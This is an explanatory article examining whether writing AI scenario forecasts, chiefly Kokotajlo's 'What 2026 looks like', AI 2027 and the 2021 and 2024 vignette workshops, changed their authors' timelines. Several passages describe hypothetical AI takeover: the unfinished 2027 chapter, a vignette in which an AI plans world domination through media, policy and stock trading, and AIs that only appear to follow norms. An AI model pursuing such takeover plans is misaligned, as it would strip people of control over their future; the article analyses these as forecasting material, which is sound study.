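# Documented cases of AI scenario writing changing its authors' forecasts

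## Scenario forecasts and how to tell what changed them

A scenario forecast is a detailed, step-by-step story of how the future might go, usually with dates. Short scenarios are also called vignettes. Companies and military planners have used scenarios for decades. CFG, a European think tank, drew on scenario projects by the oil company Shell and the research institute RAND when it prepared its own stories about advanced AI. The best-known scenarios about AI come from Daniel Kokotajlo and the group he founded, the AI Futures Project. In August 2021 he posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year account of the five years ahead. After working at OpenAI, he wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. The group published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026.

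Scenario forecasts are written partly to reach readers, who tend to find a story more pressing than an abstract argument. Kokotajlo and his co-authors claim that writers benefit too, because working out a story in detail changes what they believe about the future. This claim can be checked against the forecasters' own record. They have published dates and probabilities for years, often with reasons, so one can compare their beliefs before, during and after a writing project and see what they credit for any change.

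### A story and a probability

An ordinary forecast estimates how likely one event is to happen by a given date. A scenario combines hundreds of such predictions into one story, so it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Kokotajlo acknowledged this to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and described scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting, not a replacement for it.

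In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that nobody can predict with much confidence what goals a future AI will have, but the team forced itself to pick a specific answer for the story, one it thought perhaps 10% or 20% likely. On the largest questions, such as whether the AIs would share human goals and how involved governments would get, the team tried to write what it thought most likely.

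Picking the most likely event at every step produces a misleading story. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the most likely course leaves it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The resulting story is too calm, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably erred a little in that direction.

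### Writing forward

Kokotajlo described his method at the top of *What 2026 looks like*. The writer starts with a history of 2022, then "condition[s] on it", which means treating everything in it as having happened, and writes a history of 2023, repeating the process for each later year. Each year is therefore forecast from the years already written, so the writer never has to forecast 2026 directly from the present. The probability of the whole story is the probability of the first year, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

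He contrasted this with the way most people write stories, which is to work backwards from an ending they already have in mind. An author who fixes the ending in advance can't learn where events lead by writing the story.

The *AI 2027* team worked the same way, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. The team wrote the second ending as a branch from roughly the same starting point because it wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so that half of the project was closer to working backwards from a chosen outcome.

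### The claim that writing reveals plausibility

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that writing out a concrete example can show "that a possibility is more or less plausible than you thought". The foreword to *AI 2027* repeats the idea almost word for word. He explained it most fully in the interview with Collier. Sometimes, he said, a forecaster games out a possibility they had dismissed as crazy and finds that each step makes perfect sense. Other times the forecaster expects something to happen, tries to spell out how, and finds plot holes that won't close. Such holes often come from a missing mechanism, meaning a cause, a constraint or an actor's response that would change the story's course.

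Finding one workable path to an outcome should barely raise the probability of that exact path, which stays tiny. It should raise the probability of the broader outcome, but mostly for someone who doubted it because they couldn't see how it would ever come about. Someone who doubted it for another reason, such as a long history of failed predictions, has learned much less. Psychological experiments also suggest that vivid detail can make an outcome feel more likely without adding any evidence.

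Failing to write a path is also ambiguous, because there may be no path or the author may have run out of ideas. Kokotajlo admitted that at many points in 2021 he judged a step implausible, couldn't think of anything better and moved on. So an implausible step in a scenario doesn't automatically lower anyone's forecast.

Writing a scenario can also help an author notice a new question, which is easy to confuse with a change of belief. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings and their place in the world once his story had reached that point. Noticing a question like this is useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't necessarily change any of their probabilities.

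### Medians, modes and milestones

Most of the record consists of dates, and a date can summarise a forecast in more than one way. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. For example, a forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The modal year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2030, because the cumulative probability rises from 45% at the end of 2029 to 55% at the end of 2030.

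The mode, or most likely year, can also stay the same when the forecast changes. If the same person moves ten percentage points of probability from 2028 to the distant future, the total by the end of 2030 drops to 45% and the median moves past 2030, but the mode is still 2027.

When the team published *AI 2027*, 2027 was its modal year, and its members' medians were somewhat later. In early 2026 several newspapers compared that mode with the output of a newer model and reported the gap as a delay. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the comparison mixed two different statistics.

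A forecast date also means little unless readers know which milestone it refers to. The definitions below follow the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | The coding milestone in the forecast that came out with *AI 2027*; somewhat stronger than Automated Coder |
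| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding; the group's coding milestone since December 2025 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do all AI research and development, which makes human researchers obsolete |
| AGI, or TED-AI ("top-expert-dominating AI") | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
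| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A forecaster's timelines are their beliefs about when such milestones will arrive. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding or AI research to superintelligence, and people argue about its speed as much as about when it will start.

The AI Futures Project estimates when the coding milestones will arrive using timelines models, which turn assumptions about AI progress into a distribution of dates. The early versions relied heavily on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Filan recorded his interview, he gave the latest figure as 14 hours, meaning that the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 14 hours. The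 model extends the trend in time horizons, and its forecast depends on how fast the horizon will grow and how long it must be before an AI can take over all coding.

A forecaster can therefore publish a new date without changing their mind, by answering a different question. The move from superhuman coder to AC is one example. In another, in August 2026, the group decided that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its members had not agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing it down.

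### What can move a forecast

A change of belief counts as coming from writing if the author attributes it to working out the story itself. At least four other explanations could also account for such a change.

Besides writing a scenario, building a quantitative model alongside it can change the same people's forecasts. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its timelines model had pushed back its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, and that these improvements had changed its members' forecasts more than new evidence had. Colleagues can influence forecasts too. In mid-2024, Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier, to 2035, which he attributed at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Critics can also change forecasts by finding mistakes.

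Events also change forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts on 10 November 2026. Kokotajlo, who had expected faster progress than the others, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the authors thought one would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason was a METR report, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

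A finished scenario can also change forecasts by giving forecasters predictions to compare with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story with what had happened and found quantitative progress running at about 65% of the story's pace. By August 2026 the group was using an estimate of about 75%, which would put AC in mid-2027. The story made the comparison possible, but the new information came from events, so this is better counted as a change from events than as a change from writing.

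### Why the causes are hard to separate

The most obvious difficulty is that forecasters can forget why they changed their forecasts. Lifland's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. He later wrote that he had forgotten exactly why, but guessed that progress had been faster than he expected. Some of the early numbers are also reconstructions. For 2018, the AI Futures Project found only that Kokotajlo had given a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and inferred that this "maybe" meant a median of 2070.

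The projects also take a long time. Lifland wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before publication, and in that time the team built forecasts, talked to colleagues and read the news. According to the foreword, the work also involved about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of companies and governments, and feedback from over 100 people. The story and the forecasts shaped each other. Lifland told Filan that the team used its early forecasts of computing power directly in the story, while the timelines forecast came late and mostly explained dates the story already contained.

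In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the timelines model. He added that he probably found it convincing because events, such as slower gains from the first stage of AI training, had already shaped his intuitions. Colleagues, a model and the news all contributed to the one-year shift, and it is hard to see how anyone, including Kokotajlo, could separate their effects.

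The dates in a story also aren't a reliable guide to its author's beliefs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story centred on 2027 after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, because he still considered 2027 the most likely year and because changing the story would have been annoying.

A proper test would need a comparison group of forecasters who had the same information, models and colleagues but wrote no story. These projects had none. The people reporting that scenario writing changed their forecasts also have an interest in crediting the writing, since they write scenarios professionally and cite such changes as a reason to do it. But an author might also give the writing too little credit, because a quantitative model is a more respectable reason for changing one's mind than a piece of fiction.

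### Grades of evidence

Given all this, reports of changed forecasts deserve very different amounts of weight. From the most to the least direct support for the claim, they fall into these grades:

- Numbers before and after, with writing named as the cause. An example would be a forecaster who publishes a median of 2035, writes a scenario, publishes a median of 2031, and explains that an obstacle she had counted on fell apart when she tried to write it in.
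- Writing named, but no numbers. Lifland told Filan that the team tried for a while to write a good ending with more time to make AI safe, and could not produce one that seemed realistic. The writing clearly taught the team something, but nobody recorded how far any probability moved.
- Numbers that moved for another stated reason. When Lifland's AGI median went from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, he credited early results from the timelines model and higher AI scores than he had guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The story may have played some part, but he doesn't mention it.
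- A change prompted by critics. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had most Americans getting their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit, and he added a note calling this probably an exaggeration after Katja Grace, another AI forecaster, pointed it out. Here the writing helped indirectly, by giving a reader something definite to correct.
- No recorded change. If an author gave the same number before and after, that is some evidence that the writing had little effect on that number. If nobody wrote a number down, the case is simply uninformative.

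## What 2026 Looks Like, 2021

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on the discussion site LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which could continue a passage of text but, according to Astral Codex Ten, couldn't keep up a conversation. Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wrote the story for a workshop on vignettes. In explaining his reasons, he quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who had asked for a year-by-year path to an "insane intelligence explosion", with world GDP for each year. Shlegeris had said he couldn't write a plausible one himself, except one with a ridiculously fast takeoff.

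Kokotajlo found the story hard to write. It needed so much detail that he had to make a lot up, and to keep it realistic he kept asking himself what would actually happen next. This made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", he reported. He didn't put a number on his uncertainty, and it's impossible to tell whether the exercise widened his range of dates.

The story has one author, who thanked everyone at the workshop, people at his own organisation and at the research group AI Impacts, and individual researchers such as Carl Shulman for their help. He suspected he was forgetting others who had influenced him even more. If one of his beliefs changed during those months, a conversation could have changed it as easily as writing the story.

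### The five years

In the story's 2022, the big AI companies have replaced GPT-3 with models of similar size that also learn from images. Their chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic. Programmers start combining many uses of a model into what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies. For example, one component interprets a request and activates another that does the shopping.

By 2023 the largest models have about half a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn the money back in about a year. Hype is enormous, although most of the new products don't work yet.

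In the scenario's 2024, companies refine the models they have instead of building much bigger ones, and the largest training run uses about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hype about AI fades. New factories ease the chip shortage, while the United States and China use export controls and tariffs to fight over chips. Governments and political campaigns use AI to produce and fine-tune propaganda.

In "What 2026 Looks Like", AIs learn in 2025 to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers achieve this by placing a language model inside a larger system and training the whole system by trial and error. They now care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps to see whether AIs will misbehave, but the results could support almost any conclusion.

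In the scenario's 2026, the same technique finally produces useful AI assistants, which can also play video games with their users. Stocks soar and chips are scarce again, but world GDP isn't growing any faster. The internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Chatbots talk about their feelings and complain that the system is unjust.

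Kokotajlo adapted the story's training costs from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that prices and algorithms would improve about 50% faster than she expected and that companies would be a bit less willing to spend. By the story's 2025, better methods have cut the computation needed for a giant model to a tenth, and cheaper hardware has cut the price of that computation to a tenth, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. He extrapolated the political and cultural parts much more loosely, from trends such as growing censorship on social media.

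### The unfinished 2027 chapter

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story to "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", the singularity being the point at which AI drives change too fast for people to follow. He posted the first five years to get feedback for writing the rest. In a December 2022 review of *What 2026 looks like*, he said he had drafted part of a chapter on 2027, in which takeoff begins and AI takes over, and that he expected the story to reach the singularity in around 2028 or 2029. But he found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about, wanted to get the earlier years online first, and never finished. He had also joined OpenAI, and Astral Codex Ten noted that the job limited how freely he could speculate in public.

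Kokotajlo thought many readers had misunderstood the story because the 2027 chapter never appeared. People who expected AGI to take 20 years or more had read the story up to 2026 and agreed with it, but he thought they hadn't noticed how close the AIs of the 2026 chapter were to speeding up AI research and being able to take over. He asked them to name any crucial ability that those AIs didn't have in some weak but fast-improving form. This is a good use of a scenario, because anyone who accepts the story up to 2026 but rejects the takeover in 2027 has to say what would prevent it.

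It is harder to say whether the writing persuaded Kokotajlo himself. In the review he said takeover looked imminent because of "how things shook out as the story developed", which sounds like a discovery he made by writing. A few sentences later he said he had used existing trends and models as a skeleton, that these predicted the takeover, and that "the story was flesh on those bones". If the second account is right, he could have reached roughly the same ending without writing a story.

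His dates fit the second account better, since he recalled already having a median of about 2029 when he wrote. The draft's timeline was somewhat earlier than that median, but he never said the gap was a reason to change his median. Such stories may tend to finish early anyway, because they leave out unlikely events, including wars and financial crashes, that would delay everything after them.

He also seems to have applied his own rule unevenly. He has said that a forecaster who can't fix the holes in a plot should doubt the outcome, but when he got stuck at takeover, he blamed the difficulty of the subject and still expected a takeover. That may well have been reasonable, since being confused about how an AI would seize power is different from finding that it couldn't. But if an author counts the easy steps as evidence for an outcome and excuses the hard ones, writing can only make the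 outcome seem more likely.

### Kokotajlo's dates, 2018 to 2022

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project pieced together a history of Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI. Several of the figures are less certain than they appear in a list of years.

| Time | Median | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from his 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from his 40% chance of the same thing |
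| November 2020 | 2030 | His own statement, but about a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His recollection in December 2022 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | His later statement that it had been 2027 since 2022 |

The project guessed each of the first two medians from a single point on Kokotajlo's forecast. His probability for 2040 rose by only ten percentage points between 2018 and early 2020, but the project's medians for those dates differ by twenty years.

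The next drop, to 2030, is also twenty years, but his stated probabilities changed much more, from a 40% chance by 2040 to a 50% chance by 2030 within a year. Between those two forecasts, OpenAI released GPT-3. Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat that GPT-3 was when he came to think advanced AI would probably arrive in his lifetime, and "maybe in this decade or so". In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo (2020) wrote on 5 November that his timelines and those of many colleagues had been shortening, and that he was rethinking his priorities as a result. He published the story nine months later.

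The November 2020 figure refers to the point of no return, not to AGI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defined this point as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. He thought this could happen years before anyone deploys AGI. In one of his examples, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2030 could easily have a later median for AGI.

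Kokotajlo's AGI median may have fallen by more than one year between November 2020 and August 2021, while he was preparing or writing the story, but it's unlikely that most of his total fall since early 2020 happened then. If his median went from 2050 in early 2020 to 2029 in August 2021, it fell by 21 years. For more than half of that to come after November, his AGI median that month would have had to be about 2040, a decade after his median for the point of no return. That is hard to reconcile with his memory of how GPT-3 affected him.

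In 2021 Kokotajlo also wrote a short document called "The Master Argument for <10-year Timelines", which he mentioned in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had a case for short timelines that didn't depend on the story, and he has never said that the story led him to his median of 2029. People he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that the story seemed about right, so it probably recorded what some insiders already expected.

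Kokotajlo's median then moved from 2029 to 2027 by the end of 2022. The AI Futures Project mentions this drop alongside his move to OpenAI, which it dates to late 2022, although it also quotes him saying he joined early that year. He wrote in his review that most of the change came from public information, not from anything secret he saw at the company, but he didn't list that information. He did mention that AI had learned to play Diplomacy sooner than he expected, though in a way less useful for other tasks, and that ChatGPT's reception had put his chatbot-centred story back on trend.

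Comparing the story with events doesn't explain the move to 2027 very well. When a reader suggested that the 2022 chapter had been too optimistic about AI and that he should lengthen his timelines slightly, he admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those available to the public. By that measure, progress was slower than in his story, yet his median moved closer by two years.

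In the review, Kokotajlo also wrote that he had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda. Although this change was at most about a year old, he was "not sure why" it had happened and wrote that he might just be in a more optimistic mood.

### How chatbots would describe themselves

Kokotajlo told Collier that writing the story led him to ask how chatbots would come to see themselves. By its 2026 chapter, hundreds of millions of people are talking to chatbots regularly, and some of them are bound to ask a chatbot what it's like to be one. This is the clearest effect he attributes to writing, and it doesn't concern dates.

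Kokotajlo answered by following the incentives. Companies train chatbots to give answers that users like. Users are disappointed by a chatbot that can't describe itself, so companies train it on the facts about what it is. A chatbot that contradicts itself is embarrassing, so they also train it to give a consistent account. The easiest consistent account would be that neural networks have no feelings, but users find this boring and many don't believe it. Some companies in the story try to insist on it anyway, but users get around them with euphemisms, such as "anticipation of negative reward" for pain. The companies settle for making chatbots give a disclaimer first. The chatbots end up describing pains and pleasures, an unjust status quo, and a future in which humans and AIs live in harmony. He named the result "chatbot class consciousness", after Marx.

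At least one reader found the idea obvious in hindsight and couldn't believe they hadn't thought of it. Writing the scenario forward in time had led Kokotajlo to a question that hardly anyone was asking in 2021, and to a reasoned answer. But he had no earlier opinion for the writing to change, and he never gave his answer a probability.

In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot complained that the company was silencing "Sydney", a persona that talked about its feelings, and a reader cited the complaints as a sign that this section of the story had been prescient. But in October 2023, Kokotajlo reversed the forecast in a comment under the story. He still thought he had been right about the direction of market pressure, since plenty of people wanted chatbots that would discuss such things freely. However, he thought he had overestimated how much that pressure would matter. He now expected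 the best models to be the largest ones, controlled by a handful of big technology companies. With so little competition, those companies could all train their chatbots to avoid talk of sentience, ethics or AI rights. Smaller companies would serve dissatisfied users, but with worse models, and most people would use the best ones most of the time. He therefore expected the big companies to win outright, without even the compromise over disclaimers.

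Kokotajlo added that he could probably have seen this in 2021 if he had thought longer and more carefully. The missing mechanism was already in the story. In the 2023 chapter, models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Early in the 2026 chapter, small firms can't afford to build their own large models, so they use Google's and accept its censorship. A few pages later, he has customers pressuring the companies into doing what they want. He didn't notice that the two passages conflict, even though he had written everything down in one place.

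The reversal also turned out to be only half right. In 2026, Kokotajlo told Collier that companies had indeed begun by making chatbots deny having feelings, but that most had since stopped. He said Anthropic put a lot of effort into shaping a character for its chatbot Claude, while OpenAI presented its own more as a tool. Collier objected that Anthropic's approach came from its developers' convictions, not from customers. Kokotajlo replied that the market could still reward the choice and lead others to copy it, but conceded that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He also admitted he hadn't foreseen a feedback loop in which people post strange chatbot conversations online and the posts become training data for later models.

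### Objections from readers

One reader asked whether writing in one-year steps had biased the dates. The reader imagined two copies of the same author, one writing a chapter for every year and the other a chapter for every two years. They might tell nearly the same story, but the second copy's would take twice as long, so events the first expected in 2023 and 2024 would happen in 2024 and 2026. The reader doubted that the effect would be so extreme, but would have been surprised to find none.

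This is a serious worry, because a writer is likely to feel that each chapter needs about the same amount of news. That pressure should have little effect on trends that already come with dates, such as the falling cost of computation, but more on vaguer events. For example, Kokotajlo had no trend to show that the hype would fade in 2024 rather than in 2025 or 2027.

The outcomes don't show a strong bias in either direction. If the length of the steps had stretched or compressed the whole story, most of the dates should be wrong in the same direction. But Diplomacy-playing AI arrived in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, and American export controls on chips came two years earlier, while the new chip factories came later. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Still, one story is too little evidence to be sure, and a bias could still affect the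 part that nobody can check yet, which is how soon takeover follows the age of the AI assistant.

In the first round of comments, another critic thought that culture changes more slowly than the story allowed. The critic said a stereotype about lonely people who befriend chatbots might take ten years to spread instead of one, and that the internet would also take longer to split. Kokotajlo defended his prediction about the stereotype but partly conceded the point about the internet. He agreed that it was probably too bold to have the Western right using its own complete set of online services by about 2024, and that most people on the right would still be on Facebook. This prediction turned out years later to be one of the story's weakest parts.

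Other readers thought models would grow much faster than in the story. It gave models half a trillion parameters in 2023, only about three times as many as GPT-3, which was itself over a hundred times larger than the model before it. Because the story gave a definite number, Kokotajlo could say in advance what would change his mind. When one of these readers passed on a rumour that the next model might have 32 trillion parameters, he said that such a model would surprise him and shorten his timelines, unless it performed worse than its size suggested.

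The longest argument under *What 2026 looks like* was about the ending that Kokotajlo hadn't published. After he wrote that he expected the singularity around 2027 to 2029, one commenter rejected the idea that anyone could build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun, within eight years. Kokotajlo answered that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart for materials very quickly, and cited a paper called *Eternity in Six Hours*. Another commenter replied that the plan would deliver so much energy to Mercury that the machines there would melt. Kokotajlo pointed out a flaw in the objection's physics but accepted that getting rid of the heat was a real and tricky problem, and said he would ask the paper's authors about it. One of them agreed in the same discussion that it was far from trivial and might slow things down. The objection concerns what a superintelligence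 could build after AGI, so it gave Kokotajlo little reason to move his date for AGI itself.

### How the story held up

Kokotajlo had invited anyone who criticized his accuracy to produce their own story from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. The first systematic check of his predictions was favorable. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, Spicer (2025) selected 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are each too low by one.) The completely correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Spicer spent only about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much.

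Spicer had the impression that the story's technical predictions did better than its predictions about society. For example, it put the largest training run of 2024 at 5×10²⁵ operations, exactly matching the research group Epoch AI's central estimate in June of that year. One would expect this pattern if the story's accuracy came mostly from extending trends, because Kokotajlo had numbers to extend for technology but had to imagine how people would behave.

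His own assessment, in the 2026 interview with Collier, is similar. He was pleased to have foreseen AI agents and models that reason for longer before answering. In 2021 he had written of models that produce notes to themselves, which developers now call chain of thought, and of bureaucracies that closely resemble today's systems of cooperating agents. He said he got there by asking what the obvious next step was after each advance. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write out its working, and several models can check one another's work. This is the method of writing forward applied to technology, so writing the story may have helped, although a forecaster could have made the same short chain of inferences in a list.

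Kokotajlo thought he had slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI. The story has hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, and he put the real number in the billions. He accepted that he had been too optimistic about how fast companies could build chip factories, though his predictions were too vague to show by how much.

On propaganda, Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed". There was some, but less than he feared, and the internet didn't divide into separate political territories. He used to attribute this to governments, companies and campaigns being slow to adopt the technology, but he had come to doubt that explanation and suspect that he had wrongly assumed a political trend would continue. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he assumed that they would soon use AI the same way and that the right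 would build its own internet in response. Instead the practice went out of fashion, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies moved towards Donald Trump or towards neutrality. Kokotajlo remained very unsure how much hidden influence AI has on public opinion, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

His mistake about games is the easiest to explain. He had seen AI master games in the 2010s, so he expected developers to combine that work with language models, first through Diplomacy and then through video games. Developers did train language models by trial and error, but on mathematics, coding and web research. When a reader asked in 2025 what he would change in the remaining chapters, he said the main change would be less emphasis on video games.

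The prediction that assistants would play games with their users was wrong for a simpler reason. An AI has to process a constant stream of images to play most video games, which is very expensive, and the feature would bring in little extra revenue. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side. Game-playing companions follow naturally from the earlier events in the story, and writing the scene did not prompt him to ask what they would cost.

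## Scenario-writing workshops, 2021 and 2024

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* at a workshop where other people were also writing, and Lifland helped run a similar workshop in early 2024. Workshops could be better evidence than one author's record because many people with different views do the same exercise on the same day, and the organisers can ask everyone the same questions. But the organisers of these two workshops didn't publish what participants believed before they started writing.

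### The AI Impacts Vignettes Workshop

The AI Impacts workshop took place online on Friday 25 and Saturday 26 June 2021. Kokotajlo and Katja Grace organised it after a trial day some months earlier. Kokotajlo's announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), suggested coming on Friday if this counted as work and on Saturday if it counted as play. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, and anyone who didn't want to write could just give criticism.

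Writers drafted a plausible history of the future, concentrating on whatever mattered for AI. Other participants criticised the implausible parts, the writers revised them, and the process repeated. The announcement gave two sample criticisms. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?", which a critic might ask when a powerful actor does nothing as events unfold. The other asked the writer to explain why and how twenty nations in an imagined story would promise each other not to build AI agents.

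Both questions test whether a mechanism is missing. A writer who has no answer has reason to doubt the story's outcome, and a good answer might persuade a critic who had dismissed it.

*AI Vignettes Project* (2021), AI Impacts' description of the wider effort, has writers revise until criticisms of realism "subside". This is a sensible place to stop editing, but the story may still be unlikely. Critics also stop objecting when they get tired, or when the writer has replaced a surprising event with a vague one.

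According to the announcement, the exercise would help participants better understand their own views, which is a more modest aim than changing them. When a critic asks, a participant may discover that they had always assumed a government would step in before things got dangerous, but their views may not change as a result.

The project also aimed to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions, especially theories in which AI causes human extinction and proposals for avoiding it. This aim was closer to Kokotajlo's claim about writing. AI Impacts had run two small workshops by October 2021, but its description of the project didn't mention any view that had passed or failed the check.

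### The vignettes of 2021

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, wrote two of the workshop's other vignettes and believed neither of them. *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over The World* is a comic dialogue between Brian, who wants to rule the world, and Pinky, his AI. Pinky estimates that taking over will take at least 15 years. It can replace call centres, advertising and the entire software industry within a few years and earn trillions of dollars, but it needs about five years to dominate the media and another five to control most government policy. Copies of Pinky diverge as they learn, so they can't coordinate reliably. New technology requires physical experiments, and Pinky expects to build and run fusion power experiments less than ten times as fast as people do.

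Wentworth had assumed that intelligence wouldn't remove the main obstacles to a takeover so that he could explore what those obstacles might be. When readers attacked the assumptions, he often agreed with them. One doubted that copies of an AI would find it so hard to coordinate, and Wentworth replied that he didn't expect them to either, but thought it was possible. Another thought an AI could earn 2% a day on the stock market, which would multiply its money about 140-fold in a year of trading. Wentworth thought it definitely could if it started with a small account, but that such returns would be much harder to get with larger sums.

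This way of writing makes criticism, the workshop's main tool, less useful. A forecaster who hears that an event in their story is implausible may have to change their mind, but Wentworth had chosen his implausible events on purpose, so the criticism gave him little to reconsider. He could still have learned how much the obstacles matter if they are real. In his story they only delay the takeover, which might worry a reader who had counted on them to prevent it.

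*The Language of Bird* is the transcript of an imaginary talk at a programming conference in 2028. Researchers have discovered that the brain represents concepts in tidy mathematical structures, and programmers can now import accurate copies of these into their code. An AI told to put a strawberry on a plate will do that instead of exploiting a loophole in the instruction, but the programmer must also specify that it mustn't kill anyone in the process. Bird works well for contracts between people, who already have laws and social norms, but it can't yet specify everything people want from an AI.

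Wentworth expected this future only if his own research went far better than he thought it would and most other AI research stalled. He found it useful as "a different lens" on the problem of getting AI to do what people want. The discussion in the comments went straight to technical questions, such as how an AI could learn to follow human norms rather than only appear to follow them. Writing the vignette had that benefit, but neither Wentworth nor his readers mentioned changing a forecast because of it.

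A commenter on the AI Impacts announcement wrote a much shorter story, in which AI becomes very good at producing convincing ideologies. Ideologues crowd the real researchers out of universities, the quality of computer chips falls, and the world loses the technology that caused these problems. Many years of stagnation follow. AI progress stops because of what AI has done to the people who build it, which a forecaster extending trends in computing power would probably not consider. The commenter didn't say how likely this outcome was.

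AI Impacts collected vignettes from the project, along with films and other fiction, in *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021). It rated entries by how strongly it recommended them, considering realism, ease of reading and whether they evoked a useful intuition. It called the ratings very rough and probably inconsistent. A high rating therefore doesn't show whether a story made its events seem more likely.

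The nearest thing to a participant's statement of a changed view is Kokotajlo's remark about how little he knew.

### The 2024 workshop

Lifland and the AI safety researcher Charlie Griffin reported on the later workshop in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (March 2024). They hoped that writing scenarios would expose views that are hard to make concrete, or pairs of views that are inconsistent. They also thought it might bring up considerations the writer had overlooked, such as an unexpected response from a government or company.

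The workshop had three sessions:

- In the first, each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, covering everything from the present to superintelligence.
- In the second, groups of three reviewed, discussed and revised their scenarios.
- The third was for free discussion and further revision within the groups, followed by brief feedback.

The format assumed that superintelligence would eventually arrive. A sceptic could make one of the stages last for decades, but there was no obvious place for a story in which superintelligence never arrives.

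During the second session, participants considered what their median date for superintelligence would be if they saw another participant's scenario come true up to a given stage (a conditional median). Similar questions covered the probability of disempowerment, in which humans lose control of their future, and the probability of a good future.

In an invented example, Ana has written a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2031. Her median is 2033, because she knows her story leaves out most possible causes of delay. Ben, who is in her group, has a median of 2045.

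| What they have seen happen | Ana's median | Ben's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 2033 | 2045 |
| Stage 1: by 2025, AI does hour-long coding tasks | 2033 | 2044 |
| Stage 2: by 2026, it does week-long coding tasks | 2032 | 2043 |
| Stage 3: by 2028, it does nearly all coding at one company | 2032 | 2041 |
| Stage 4: by 2030, it does all of that company's AI research | 2031 | 2032 |
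| Stage 5: in 2031, superintelligence arrives | 2031 | 2031 |

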